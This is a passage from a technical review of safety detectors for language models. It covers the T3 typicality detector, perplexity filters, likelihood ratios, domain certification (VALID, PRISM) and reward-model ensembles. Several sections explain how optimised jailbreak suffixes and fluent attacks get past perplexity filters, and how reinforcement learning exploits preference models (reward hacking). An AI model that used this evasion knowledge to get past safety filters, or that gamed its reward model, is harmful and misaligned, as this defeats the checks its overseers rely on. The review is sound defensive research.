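T3 does far better on the social media posts. DuoGuard ranks prompts much better on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the wording is ordinary and the harm is in what the user wants. The exception is AdvBench, where T3 does well even though the instructions are also plain English.

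The strongest evidence against the premise comes from an appendix, where Ganguly and colleagues tested simpler detectors on the same prompts. One of them scores a prompt by its distance to the nearest safe examples. Its AUROC on BeaverTails was 0.22, which means that in 78% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful one was closer to its nearest safe examples. The AUROC was also below 0.5 on AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct (another set of harmful instructions) and XSTest. Mahalanobis distance did worse on those three sets, with AUROCs of 0.22 to 0.27, and slightly better on BeaverTails, with 0.25. Ganguly and colleagues take these results as a sign that the older methods are inadequate. The results also mean that, at least in this embedding space, many harmful requests look more typical than ordinary safe ones.

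### What the FPR@95 figures count

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a rate of false alarms on safe prompts, but their numbers don't fit this definition.

The reported FPR@95 figures appear to measure how many harmful prompts were mistaken for safe ones. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the figure was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, it was 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The F1 scores from the second test also suggest that "safe" was the class being detected. Five weak methods all scored exactly 0.8333, which is what a detector would get under that definition by calling all 2,100 prompts safe.

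So the figures are almost certainly the share of *harmful* prompts that a detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of safe prompts pass. This changes what the figures mean but not how the detectors rank. On OffensEval, T3 would miss 2.0% of the offensive posts and DuoGuard 75.2%, with both flagging 5% of safe prompts. On HarmBench, T3 would miss 59% to 67% of harmful requests.

These numbers then don't support the claim that T3 cuts false positives by up to 40 times, because every detector in the comparison has the same false alarm rate of one safe prompt in 20. The problem doesn't affect AUROC, which is the same whichever class counts as positive.

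The headline comparison also overstates T3's advantage, because DuoGuard wasn't the best alternative on OffensEval by this measure. Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, did better, at 51.7%. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

The tests also put some of the guard models at a disadvantage. PolyGuard judges a prompt and response together, but the team gave it the same canned refusal as the response to every prompt. Llama Guard gives a yes-or-no answer, which is poorly suited to FPR@95 because that measure relies on an adjustable threshold, and its FPR@95 was 100% on most tests. When the team used Llama Guard's underlying probabilities instead, its FPR@95 on HarmBench fell to 36%, well below T3's.

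### Help from the other prompts in the batch

Two of the four measures, recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts T3 is scoring at the same time. Without the second cipher request in the worked example, the first one's nearest neighbour would be the interview question, 12.7 away. The first cipher request's ball would then include the reference prompt at distance 8, raising the request's recall from 0 to 0.25 and its coverage from 0 to 1. The request would look more familiar even though its text hadn't changed.

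A benchmark may contain hundreds of similar harmful prompts, which gives each one a near neighbour and a small, empty ball. This might explain the good result on AdvBench, whose instructions tend to resemble one another, even though distance to safe examples fails there. In live traffic, a harmful request would usually arrive among harmless ones.

Ganguly and colleagues tested how much each pair of measures contributes. On four test sets, precision and density alone gave an FPR@95 of 21% to 35%. Recall and coverage alone gave 0.1% to 4%, and all four measures together gave 0.1% to 1.6%. Most of T3's advantage therefore comes from recall and coverage, which use the rest of the batch. They conclude that each measure captures a different kind of failure and recommend using all four.

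In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage turn the method into a comparison of two samples. They say this is usually not a problem in production, because inputs there also mix the familiar and the unfamiliar. But the proportions and the batch size both matter. For ordinary prompts, the average recall is k divided by the number of new prompts. If a developer fits the one-class model on 20,000 prompts and then scores new ones 32 at a time, normal recall will be about 600 times higher than in the data used to fit the model. The developer would have to fit the model with batches like those it will score in use, and nobody has shown how well T3 works under those conditions. Precision and density avoid the problem, so their weaker results are probably a better guide for scoring one prompt at a time.

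### Harmful, or just from a different dataset?

The safe prompts in the main tests came from the same collections as the reference set, while the harmful prompts came from other datasets. A detector could therefore get a high score by recognising where a prompt came from.

OffensEval is the clearest example, because it consists of social media posts, which T3 compared with instructions written for an assistant. A harmless post about football would also look unlike an instruction. OffensEval includes inoffensive posts, and testing T3 on those would have shown how much of the separation comes from the offensive content and how much from the format.

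The same problem affects the tests on specialised subjects. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about code and about human resources, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it transfers to new domains without retraining. But the safe prompts in these tests still came from the general instruction mix. A detector that flagged every prompt about code would have done just as well on the code test, yet it would be useless to programmers because it would flag their harmless requests too.

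On WildGuardMix, a dataset of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the team counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled either "harmful" or "adversarial". Flagging a harmless request in a strange format could therefore count as a correct detection.

Some results suggest that the method responds to where a text comes from. Ganguly and colleagues illustrate the idea on their conference poster with safe prompts from Alpaca alone and a mixture of toxic text, which Mahalanobis distance separated with an AUROC of 0.94. In the benchmark tests, where the safe examples came from several collections, the AUROC for the same kind of distance was only 0.62 to 0.73 on toxic text. One explanation is that Alpaca has a uniform style, so almost anything else stands out against it.

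In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues used the original image method to tell apart MRI scans from different research collections, and one version did so perfectly in every test. They attribute this to "batch effects", small differences in how each study acquired its scans. This sensitivity is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model will work on its own scans. But none of the scans was harmful, so a safety filter built on the method could flag harmless inputs. The method was much less sensitive on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs collected to match the original ImageNet closely, where its AUROC was only 0.59.

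#### The multilingual tests

On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, T3 with the one-class support vector machine had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a geometric signature that doesn't depend on language, and that one model trained on English can be used to apply the same standard in every language.

According to the appendix, this test used 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts as safe examples and up to 800 prompts per language as harmful ones. The appendix lists no harmless prompts matched to each language, so the test can't show whether T3 would accept a harmless question in Japanese. Another distance-based detector flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

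The reference set may also have included other languages, since OpenAssistant contains conversations in many languages and the appendix mentions no language filter. Language can't fully explain the good results, because T3 did equally well on the English prompts, but those prompts still came from a different dataset than the safe ones.

#### The authors' reply

Ganguly and colleagues come closest to addressing the difference in source between safe and harmful examples in their discussion of hh-rlhf. They treated the responses that people chose as safe and the rejected responses as harmful. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, which removes that difference. Every method they tried, including T3, scored an AUROC of about 0.5.

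The team blames the data, because the "safe" responses contain a lot of toxic text and the two responses in a pair are often almost identical. That's fair, and many rejected responses are probably just less helpful, so this test doesn't prove that T3 only recognises datasets. But the appendix also lists hh-rlhf as the fourth source for the main reference set. If that's right, up to a quarter of the supposedly clean examples came from a collection that the team describes as full of profanity.

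They offer HILL, a set of harmful requests phrased as study questions, as a counterexample. In a test with 46 harmful prompts, T3 separated these requests from ordinary Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The test included no matched set of real study questions, so T3 may have learned to recognise the phrasing rather than the harm.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful prompts occupy separate regions and fails when the regions overlap. They suggest using it to screen for unusual prompts and using a slower method that can reason about intent for the difficult cases. Their conclusion is much more modest than the claim that harmful prompts are atypical by definition, and the results support it better.

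The T3 paper also argues that every safety method depends on its training data. That's true, but T3's results also depend on the choice of embedding model. When the tests were repeated with larger embedding models, T3's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. The paper emphasizes that T3 still beat the other out-of-distribution detectors, but a developer would want to know why the larger models made it worse.

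### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, in which an assistant refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. It provides both safe and toxic prompts, so the two sets are better matched than in the other tests.

For this test, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, then tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.93. Its FPR@95 was 22% to 25%, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard 3. The team suggests that Llama Guard 3's lower rate reflects overfitting to OR-Bench, although T3 was the detector fitted to OR-Bench prompts.

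The paper presents these figures as a 75% reduction in over-refusal, but the arithmetic implies that they count missed toxic prompts, in which case they don't measure over-refusal. The test also omits a detector fitted to general instructions, which most developers would start with and which might well flag many of OR-Bench's safe prompts as unfamiliar.

Still, the result is encouraging for developers who can collect borderline but acceptable requests from real users. They may not need many, since T3 came close to its best AUROC with about 1,000 safe examples in other tests. Adding another language model's written safety analysis to each prompt lowered the AUROC on OR-Bench to 0.86, perhaps because the analysis made the borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

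### Running cost

The figure of less than 6% extra computation comes from a speed test on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The system took 38.0 seconds to answer 5,000 prompts without T3, and 40.3 seconds with T3 checking the responses as it generated them. T3 does much of its work while the chip would otherwise be idle.

Ganguly and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 reference prompts instead of 40,000, and generated the responses with OPT-125M, a very small model by current standards. They chose it because it generates text quickly, which leaves the detector little time to run. A larger model would take longer over each token, which should reduce T3's relative overhead, but it might also leave less idle capacity. A larger reference set would require more comparisons.

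T3 can also check finished responses. Checking a batch of 8 to 64 responses took 60 to 156 milliseconds, which was slightly slower than DuoGuard in most cases and many times faster than Llama Guard. These tests measured only speed, and in the one accuracy test that clearly used responses, on hh-rlhf, T3 did no better than chance.

### Making harmful examples from harmless ones

Some detectors train on harmless data but also use some information about what harm looks like. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for assistants that accept pictures, trained on harmless image-text pairs. The system alters these pairs to create three kinds of artificial deviation: a text that doesn't match its image, a harmful idea inserted into an innocent request, and a change of format that could disguise what the user wants. It learns a score for each kind and adds the scores together.

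This is close to outlier exposure, except that a program makes the outliers. It needs no real attacks, but it still relies on assumptions about harm, because SelfGuard compares each input with a stored list of harmful concepts taken from safety policies. Jing and colleagues credit this kind of list to an earlier detector, JailDAM, which also trains on harmless data and then adapts while in use. They argue that matching concepts is unreliable by itself when an attacker disguises a request or splits it between the image and the text, so they add the other two scores.

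A list of concepts may help these detectors catch plainly worded harmful requests, where T3 is weakest. But the artificial mismatches bring back the older problem of flagging harmless inputs. Some of them pair a harmless picture with a harmless question about another picture, and SelfGuard learns to treat such pairs as a sign of danger. A user who uploads the wrong photograph would produce the same kind of pair.

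## Scoring text by how probable a language model finds it

A detector can use a language model to measure how unusual a text is, without embeddings or distances. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the detector can look up the probability of the token that actually came next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "purple" a probability of 0.00001.

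Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, also called its likelihood. This number is tiny for any text of useful length, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

The sum is the log-likelihood. Each token has a cost, −log p, which comes out in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Long texts cost more in total simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the cost over all N tokens and then undoing the logarithm:

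perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / N)

A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and random strings have very high perplexity, so the simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

### Filters for garbled attacks

Filtering out improbable text looked like a promising defence in 2023 because the best-known automated attack produced gibberish. The attack added a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and adjusted it over 500 steps until the assistant stopped refusing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other split the prompt into 10-token windows and flagged it if any window was too improbable.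 They set both thresholds just high enough to pass every harmful request in AdvBench without a suffix, so the filters were not designed to catch plainly worded harmful requests.

On five small chat models, the whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of the attacks and the windowed filter caught practically all of them. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 9%, reaching 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many to refuse, though they thought a flag could be useful for triggering another defence.

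They also tested attacks designed to keep perplexity low. Nearly all of these got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter to 32%. It was difficult to produce a suffix that was both fluent and effective with the optimisers of the time.

Attackers have since avoided detection by using readable prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable tokens but poorly against readable ones. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 fluent attack records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that fluent attacks succeeded 72% of the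 time against a windowed filter, compared with 74% against no defence.

False alarms also remain a problem. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied too much between ordinary texts for any single threshold to work, and recommended using the filter only alongside other defences. Feng and colleagues got some benefit from perplexity, though, by combining it with a guard model.

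### How a long conversation hides a strange passage

Perplexity is an average, so ordinary text can dilute a strange passage. Take two conversations of 200 tokens each:

| Conversation | Total cost | Average cost | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190 tokens at 1.5 nats and 10 tokens at 6 nats | 345 nats | 1.725 nats | 5.6 |
| 200 tokens at 1.9 nats | 380 nats | 1.9 nats | 6.7 |

A casual chat with a garbled instruction in the middle could have lower perplexity than a harmless chat about a slightly technical subject. Any threshold that flags the first chat would then flag the second as well.

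Scoring the text in windows solves the problem in this example. A window that consists of exactly the ten strange tokens has a perplexity of about 400. Even if the strange tokens are split evenly between two windows, each window has a perplexity of about 43. But scoring more windows creates more chances for a false alarm. If 0.5% of harmless windows exceeded the threshold independently, a harmless conversation of 20 windows would set off the alarm almost 10% of the time.

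No window size helps when the harmful part of a text isn't improbable. For example, changing "do not take these together" to "take these together" reverses medical advice without adding any improbable tokens.

### Probable but unfamiliar

These filters all assume that unfamiliar text is improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong for images. Models trained on small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

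Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation based on the typical set, the idea that T3 later applied to embeddings. An output belongs to the typical set if its cost is close to the average cost of everything the source produces. That average is the source's entropy, H, so the condition is

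|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε.

In the earlier example of a thousand flips of a biased coin, the entropy is about 325 nats, but the negative log-probability of a thousand heads in a row is only 105 nats. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would miss that run of heads, whereas a test for typicality would flag it because its negative log-probability is so far below the entropy. Similarly, when a faulty assistant repeats one sentence fifty times, the model can predict nearly every token after the first few repetitions, so the response has very low perplexity even though it is obviously strange.

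Nalisnick and colleagues tested images in batches, flagging a batch if its average log-probability was far above or below the training average. With a model trained on the photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, but only about 1% of batches of familiar photographs. This approach is harder to apply to an assistant, which usually has to judge one conversation at a time.

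The test also failed outright in some cases. A model trained on celebrity faces gave almost the same range of likelihoods to the photographs of frogs and trucks as to faces. Larger batches didn't help, because very different sources can have the same average log-likelihood.

### What a likelihood ratio cancels

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain these failures by splitting the average cost into two parts. If texts come from a source Q and the model is P, then

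average cost = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the source and the model, which is what a detector needs to measure. The second is the entropy of the incoming texts, or how unpredictable they would be even to a perfect model of their source. Simple, repetitive texts have low entropy, so a model can assign them high probability even if it was trained on nothing like them.

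Scoring the same texts with a second model makes it possible to remove the entropy H(Q). Both models' average negative log-probabilities include H(Q), so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two mismatches. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a base model on customer letters. The negative log-probabilities below are invented and given in nats per token.

| Text | Entropy | Mismatch with fine-tuned model | Cost under fine-tuned model | Cost under base model | Difference |
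| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer letters | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather bulletins | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Parcel notices | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The fine-tuned model alone scores the bulletins as more familiar than the letters. A typicality test would flag the bulletins but miss the parcel notices, which have the same average surprisal as the letters. The difference in the last column ranks all three correctly. However, the entropy cancels only on average over many texts, so the score for a single text is noisier than these averages.

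Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, applied this idea to models that many developers already have:

*S(x)* = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The logarithm of this ratio is the difference in the table, multiplied by the number of tokens. A high score means that fine-tuning made the text less probable or raised its probability only a little.

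In their most striking result, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were short sentences from film reviews. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar texts, harmful or not, was 0.008 using likelihood alone and 1.000 using the ratio. The score of 0.008 means that the review sentences almost always received a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since each additional token lowers a text's likelihood.

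That makes the comparison less impressive than it looks. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it would have removed the direct effect of length without a second model. The ratio isn't averaged, which probably helps it here, because a long familiar post has more tokens to which the fine-tuned model can assign a higher probability than the other model does. Still, length can't explain all of the ratio's advantage. When the unfamiliar texts were full-length film reviews, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 1.000. It also did better on short requests to voice assistants and similar systems, where the familiar and unfamiliar examples were close in subject. On one such set, CLINC150, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.92, although a method that used labels for the 150 kinds of familiar request reached 0.98.

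The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages (AUROC 0.87 versus 0.96). Spammers misspell words to get past filters. Both models assign misspelled words a low probability, so the ratio cancels out this evidence. The same would probably happen with the gibberish suffixes of 2023, so a developer who adopts the ratio should also keep a plain perplexity filter.

Short questions were harder still. With a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.21 on two collections of general questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and then scored the answer. For example, when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the model calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. Scoring the answer alone raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.64, and taking the question into account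 raised it to about 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, the answer alone gave 0.89 to 0.99, but taking the question into account made the scores worse than chance. A developer would have to test which version works for their model.

### When to withhold an answer

A fluent, confident response can also be wrong because the request was unfamiliar. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, using a model they had fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, the model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

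The researchers compared each summary's perplexity with a relative Mahalanobis distance computed from the model's internal representation of the summary. They fitted the background distribution to a broad collection of web pages, so the familiar data didn't need to be divided into classes. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of text from BBC articles.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity of summary | Relative distance of summary |
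| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was more confident about them than about BBC articles. In English–French translation, perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. The relative distance of the input scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other set did, so they may not have differed much from it.

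Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict a bad output. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the team used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, to measure how well each score's ranking agreed with theirs. For BBC articles, perplexity had a τ of 0.26 and the summary's distance had a τ of only 0.05. Distance therefore gives almost no information about quality when the request is familiar. For chat dialogues, the τ of perplexity fell to 0.07, so the model's confidence was least informative on unfamiliar requests, where it mattered most.

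The two scores make up for each other's weaknesses. Ren and colleagues gave each text a percentile rank on both and added the ranks. Across all the summaries, this raised τ to 0.42, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone and 0.39 for distance alone. A system can use the combined score to withhold its least promising outputs, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation. As they raised the share of summaries withheld, the system first dropped those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and it kept nearly all those of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total. Selective generation is better than refusing everything unfamiliar, since the model could summarise some of the unfamiliar articles well.

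### Assistants confined to one subject

Some operators want their assistants to refuse nearly everything unfamiliar. A bank doesn't want to pay for a chatbot that helps with homework, and a health service doesn't want one that gives tax advice. For these assistants, unfamiliar requests and unwanted requests are nearly the same, so OOD detection suits them much better than it suits a general assistant. It could still flag "Thanks, have a good weekend", which is off-topic but harmless, or miss a question about how to poison someone, which is on-topic for a medical assistant.

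Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a likelihood ratio to put a mathematical limit on off-topic responses. Their method, VALID, involves two models. A large model *L* writes a response *y* to the prompt *x*. A small guide model *G*, trained from scratch on nothing but on-topic text, then computes the probability of the response without seeing the prompt. VALID returns the response only if

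log₂ [*L(y | x)* / *G(y)*] ≤ *kN*

where *N* is the number of tokens in the response and *k* sets the strictness. If the response fails, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the system abstains.

The probability that the whole system, *M*, returns a particular response is then limited by

*M(y | x)* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G(y)*

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the system returns *y* with probability *L(y | x)* if that is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G(y)*, and never returns it otherwise. Allowing *T* attempts multiplies the probability by at most *T*, so it can't exceed *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G(y)*. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it applies to every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes an off-topic response likely, the ratio of *L(y | x)* to *G(y)* goes up and VALID rejects the response, so the only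 off-topic responses it can return are ones that remain unlikely under the attacker's prompt.

Emde and colleagues give an example in which *L* assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while *G* assigns 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones. The ratio of *L*'s probability to *G*'s is therefore 2 for each on-topic token and 10 for each off-topic one. If *k* is 2, the limit per token is 2², or 4, so the on-topic response passes and the off-topic one doesn't. For an off-topic response of 20 tokens and a single attempt, the bound is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

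#### How tight the bound is

In the main experiment, *L* was Llama 3 8B and *G* was a model with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers from PubMedQA. The off-topic responses were answers to general-knowledge questions. As an ordinary detector, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of medical ones at its best threshold.

Tighter bounds on off-topic responses also lead VALID to reject more medical answers. To get a bound of 10⁻⁵ or lower for every off-topic response in the test set, it had to reject 15% of the medical answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, the share of questions for which the system gave a correct answer and didn't reject it fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

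Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such response a year. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, an attacker who sent all ten requests a second could in principle get the least protected response about every three hours.

#### What the bound doesn't promise

The bound applies to each exact response separately, not to off-topic output as a whole. Suppose a plan for tax fraud has 40 places where either of two words would do. It then has about 10¹² versions. If each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to more than 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute a useful total. They certify a finite test set instead, and an off-topic response outside that set could have a much looser bound.

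Calling VALID's guarantee a "certificate" also makes it sound rarer than it is. Any filter that looks only at the response and always rejects certain texts gives those texts a probability of exactly zero, whatever the prompt. The usefulness of VALID, like that of such a filter, depends mainly on how well it recognises off-topic responses that nobody tested.

Since *G* isn't given the prompt, it can also accept a response that makes sense only in another context. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but a bad one when they ask how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training *L* to repeat the subject of the question in its answers. Giving *G* the prompt would undermine the guarantee, because an attacker could then try to manipulate *G* as well.

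#### A better guide model

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested VALID on more varied conversations, using real chats with many different assistants after removing the medical ones, and found that its bounds were weak. On one of these collections, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical answers to get any meaningful bound (one below 1).

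Their alternative, PRISM, starts with a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, and trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. This is outlier exposure, so PRISM, unlike VALID, needs off-topic examples, although these are easy to collect. The two best versions are PRISM-GA, which raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of off-topic ones, and PRISM-BC, which turns the guide model into a classifier. Both gave meaningful bounds on the same chats while rejecting fewer than 20% of medical answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, PRISM-BC kept 72.4% accuracy out of a possible 72.5%, while VALID kept 0.4%. VALID's result is far below the 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported, perhaps because the new tests used a broader set of off-topic responses.

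PRISM-BC's accuracy figure is probably too optimistic for a working assistant. The benchmark checks whether the system would accept the reference answers, and PRISM-BC rejected only 0.1% of the medical answers from PubMedQA. When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers instead, PRISM-BC rejected 8.6%, about the same as VALID, while PRISM-GA rejected 3.1%. One possible reason is that the classifier partly learned to recognise chatbot prose, since a Llama model wrote about a third of the off-topic training examples and ChatGPT wrote another third.

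This also complicates the most ambitious test, on medical misinformation. Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had Llama 3 8B write convincing explanations for the false ones. PRISM-BC detected these with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the original VALID and 0.84 for the pretrained guide model without further training. But the classifier could do well here by recognising Llama's style, without telling true medical claims from false ones. Emde and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. They expect it to keep a model on its subject, but not to make what it says about that subject correct or safe.

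## Finding responses that a preference model cannot judge

An assistant that stays on its subject can still give bad answers. During training, the preference model should give those answers low scores, but its scores are unreliable for responses unlike the ones people compared.

### From comparisons to scores

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. If the model gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

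P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)])

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. The training loss for each labelled pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

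The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The comparisons also provide little evidence about responses unlike the ones in them. Suppose people tended to choose the longer of two answers because it contained more information. The rules "longer is better" and "more informative is better" would fit the data about equally well, and they would give different results only for a response that was long but uninformative. If hardly any of the pairs included such a response, the model's score for it would be close to a guess.

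### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning is good at finding responses that a preference model cannot judge, because it rewards high scores even when the scores are wrong. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive, so many experiments use a set-up that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. A large "gold" preference model labels the comparisons in place of the raters. A smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the assistant is trained to score well on the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the typical result, in which both scores rise at first, then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

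The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the assistant drifts away from its starting point:

reward = *r*(response) − β log [π(response) / π₀(response)]

Here π is the assistant in training, π₀ is the assistant before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the penalty doesn't directly address the preference model's errors. It measures distance from the original assistant, but the labelled responses often came from another model. It also discourages changes that improve the assistant.

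### Reading disagreement as unfamiliarity

An alternative is to train several preference models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons, varying only random choices such as the order of the data. The models should give similar scores to responses like the labelled ones, because the data determines those scores. On unfamiliar responses, each model has to extrapolate, so their scores may differ. The spread of the scores then serves as an OOD score.

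Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean less a penalty for spread,

*R* = mean − λ × variance

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and five preference models score two candidate responses. The scores are invented.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
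| Short, correct instructions | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| The same instructions as a long poem | 3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.64 | 0.58 |

The poem wins on the mean because two models give it very high scores. It loses on the minimum, and also when λ is above about 0.25. It would still win with a λ of 0.1, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their experiments.

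The penalty discourages the assistant from writing the poem because the five models don't score it reliably. The calculation doesn't show that the poem is bad, and some users would enjoy it. Acting on this uncertainty is easier to defend in training than in a filter on users' prompts, because in training the assistant can usually find another good response and no user is refused.

The arithmetic also works only if the five models' scores are comparable, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. One model might score every response to the kettle question 10 points higher than another while making identical predictions. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

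### Does disagreement track error?

The first results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They first used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which summaries people should compare, expecting labels to be most useful where the models disagreed. With a budget of 4,096 comparisons, this did no better than choosing at random.

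To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a preference model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them calculate the ensemble's error on each pair. On the one task they tested, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several language models separately.

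Coste and colleagues got much better results with the same kind of ensemble. Their assistant had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In the main experiments, they trained five proxy models of 44 million parameters each on about 46,000 comparisons. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

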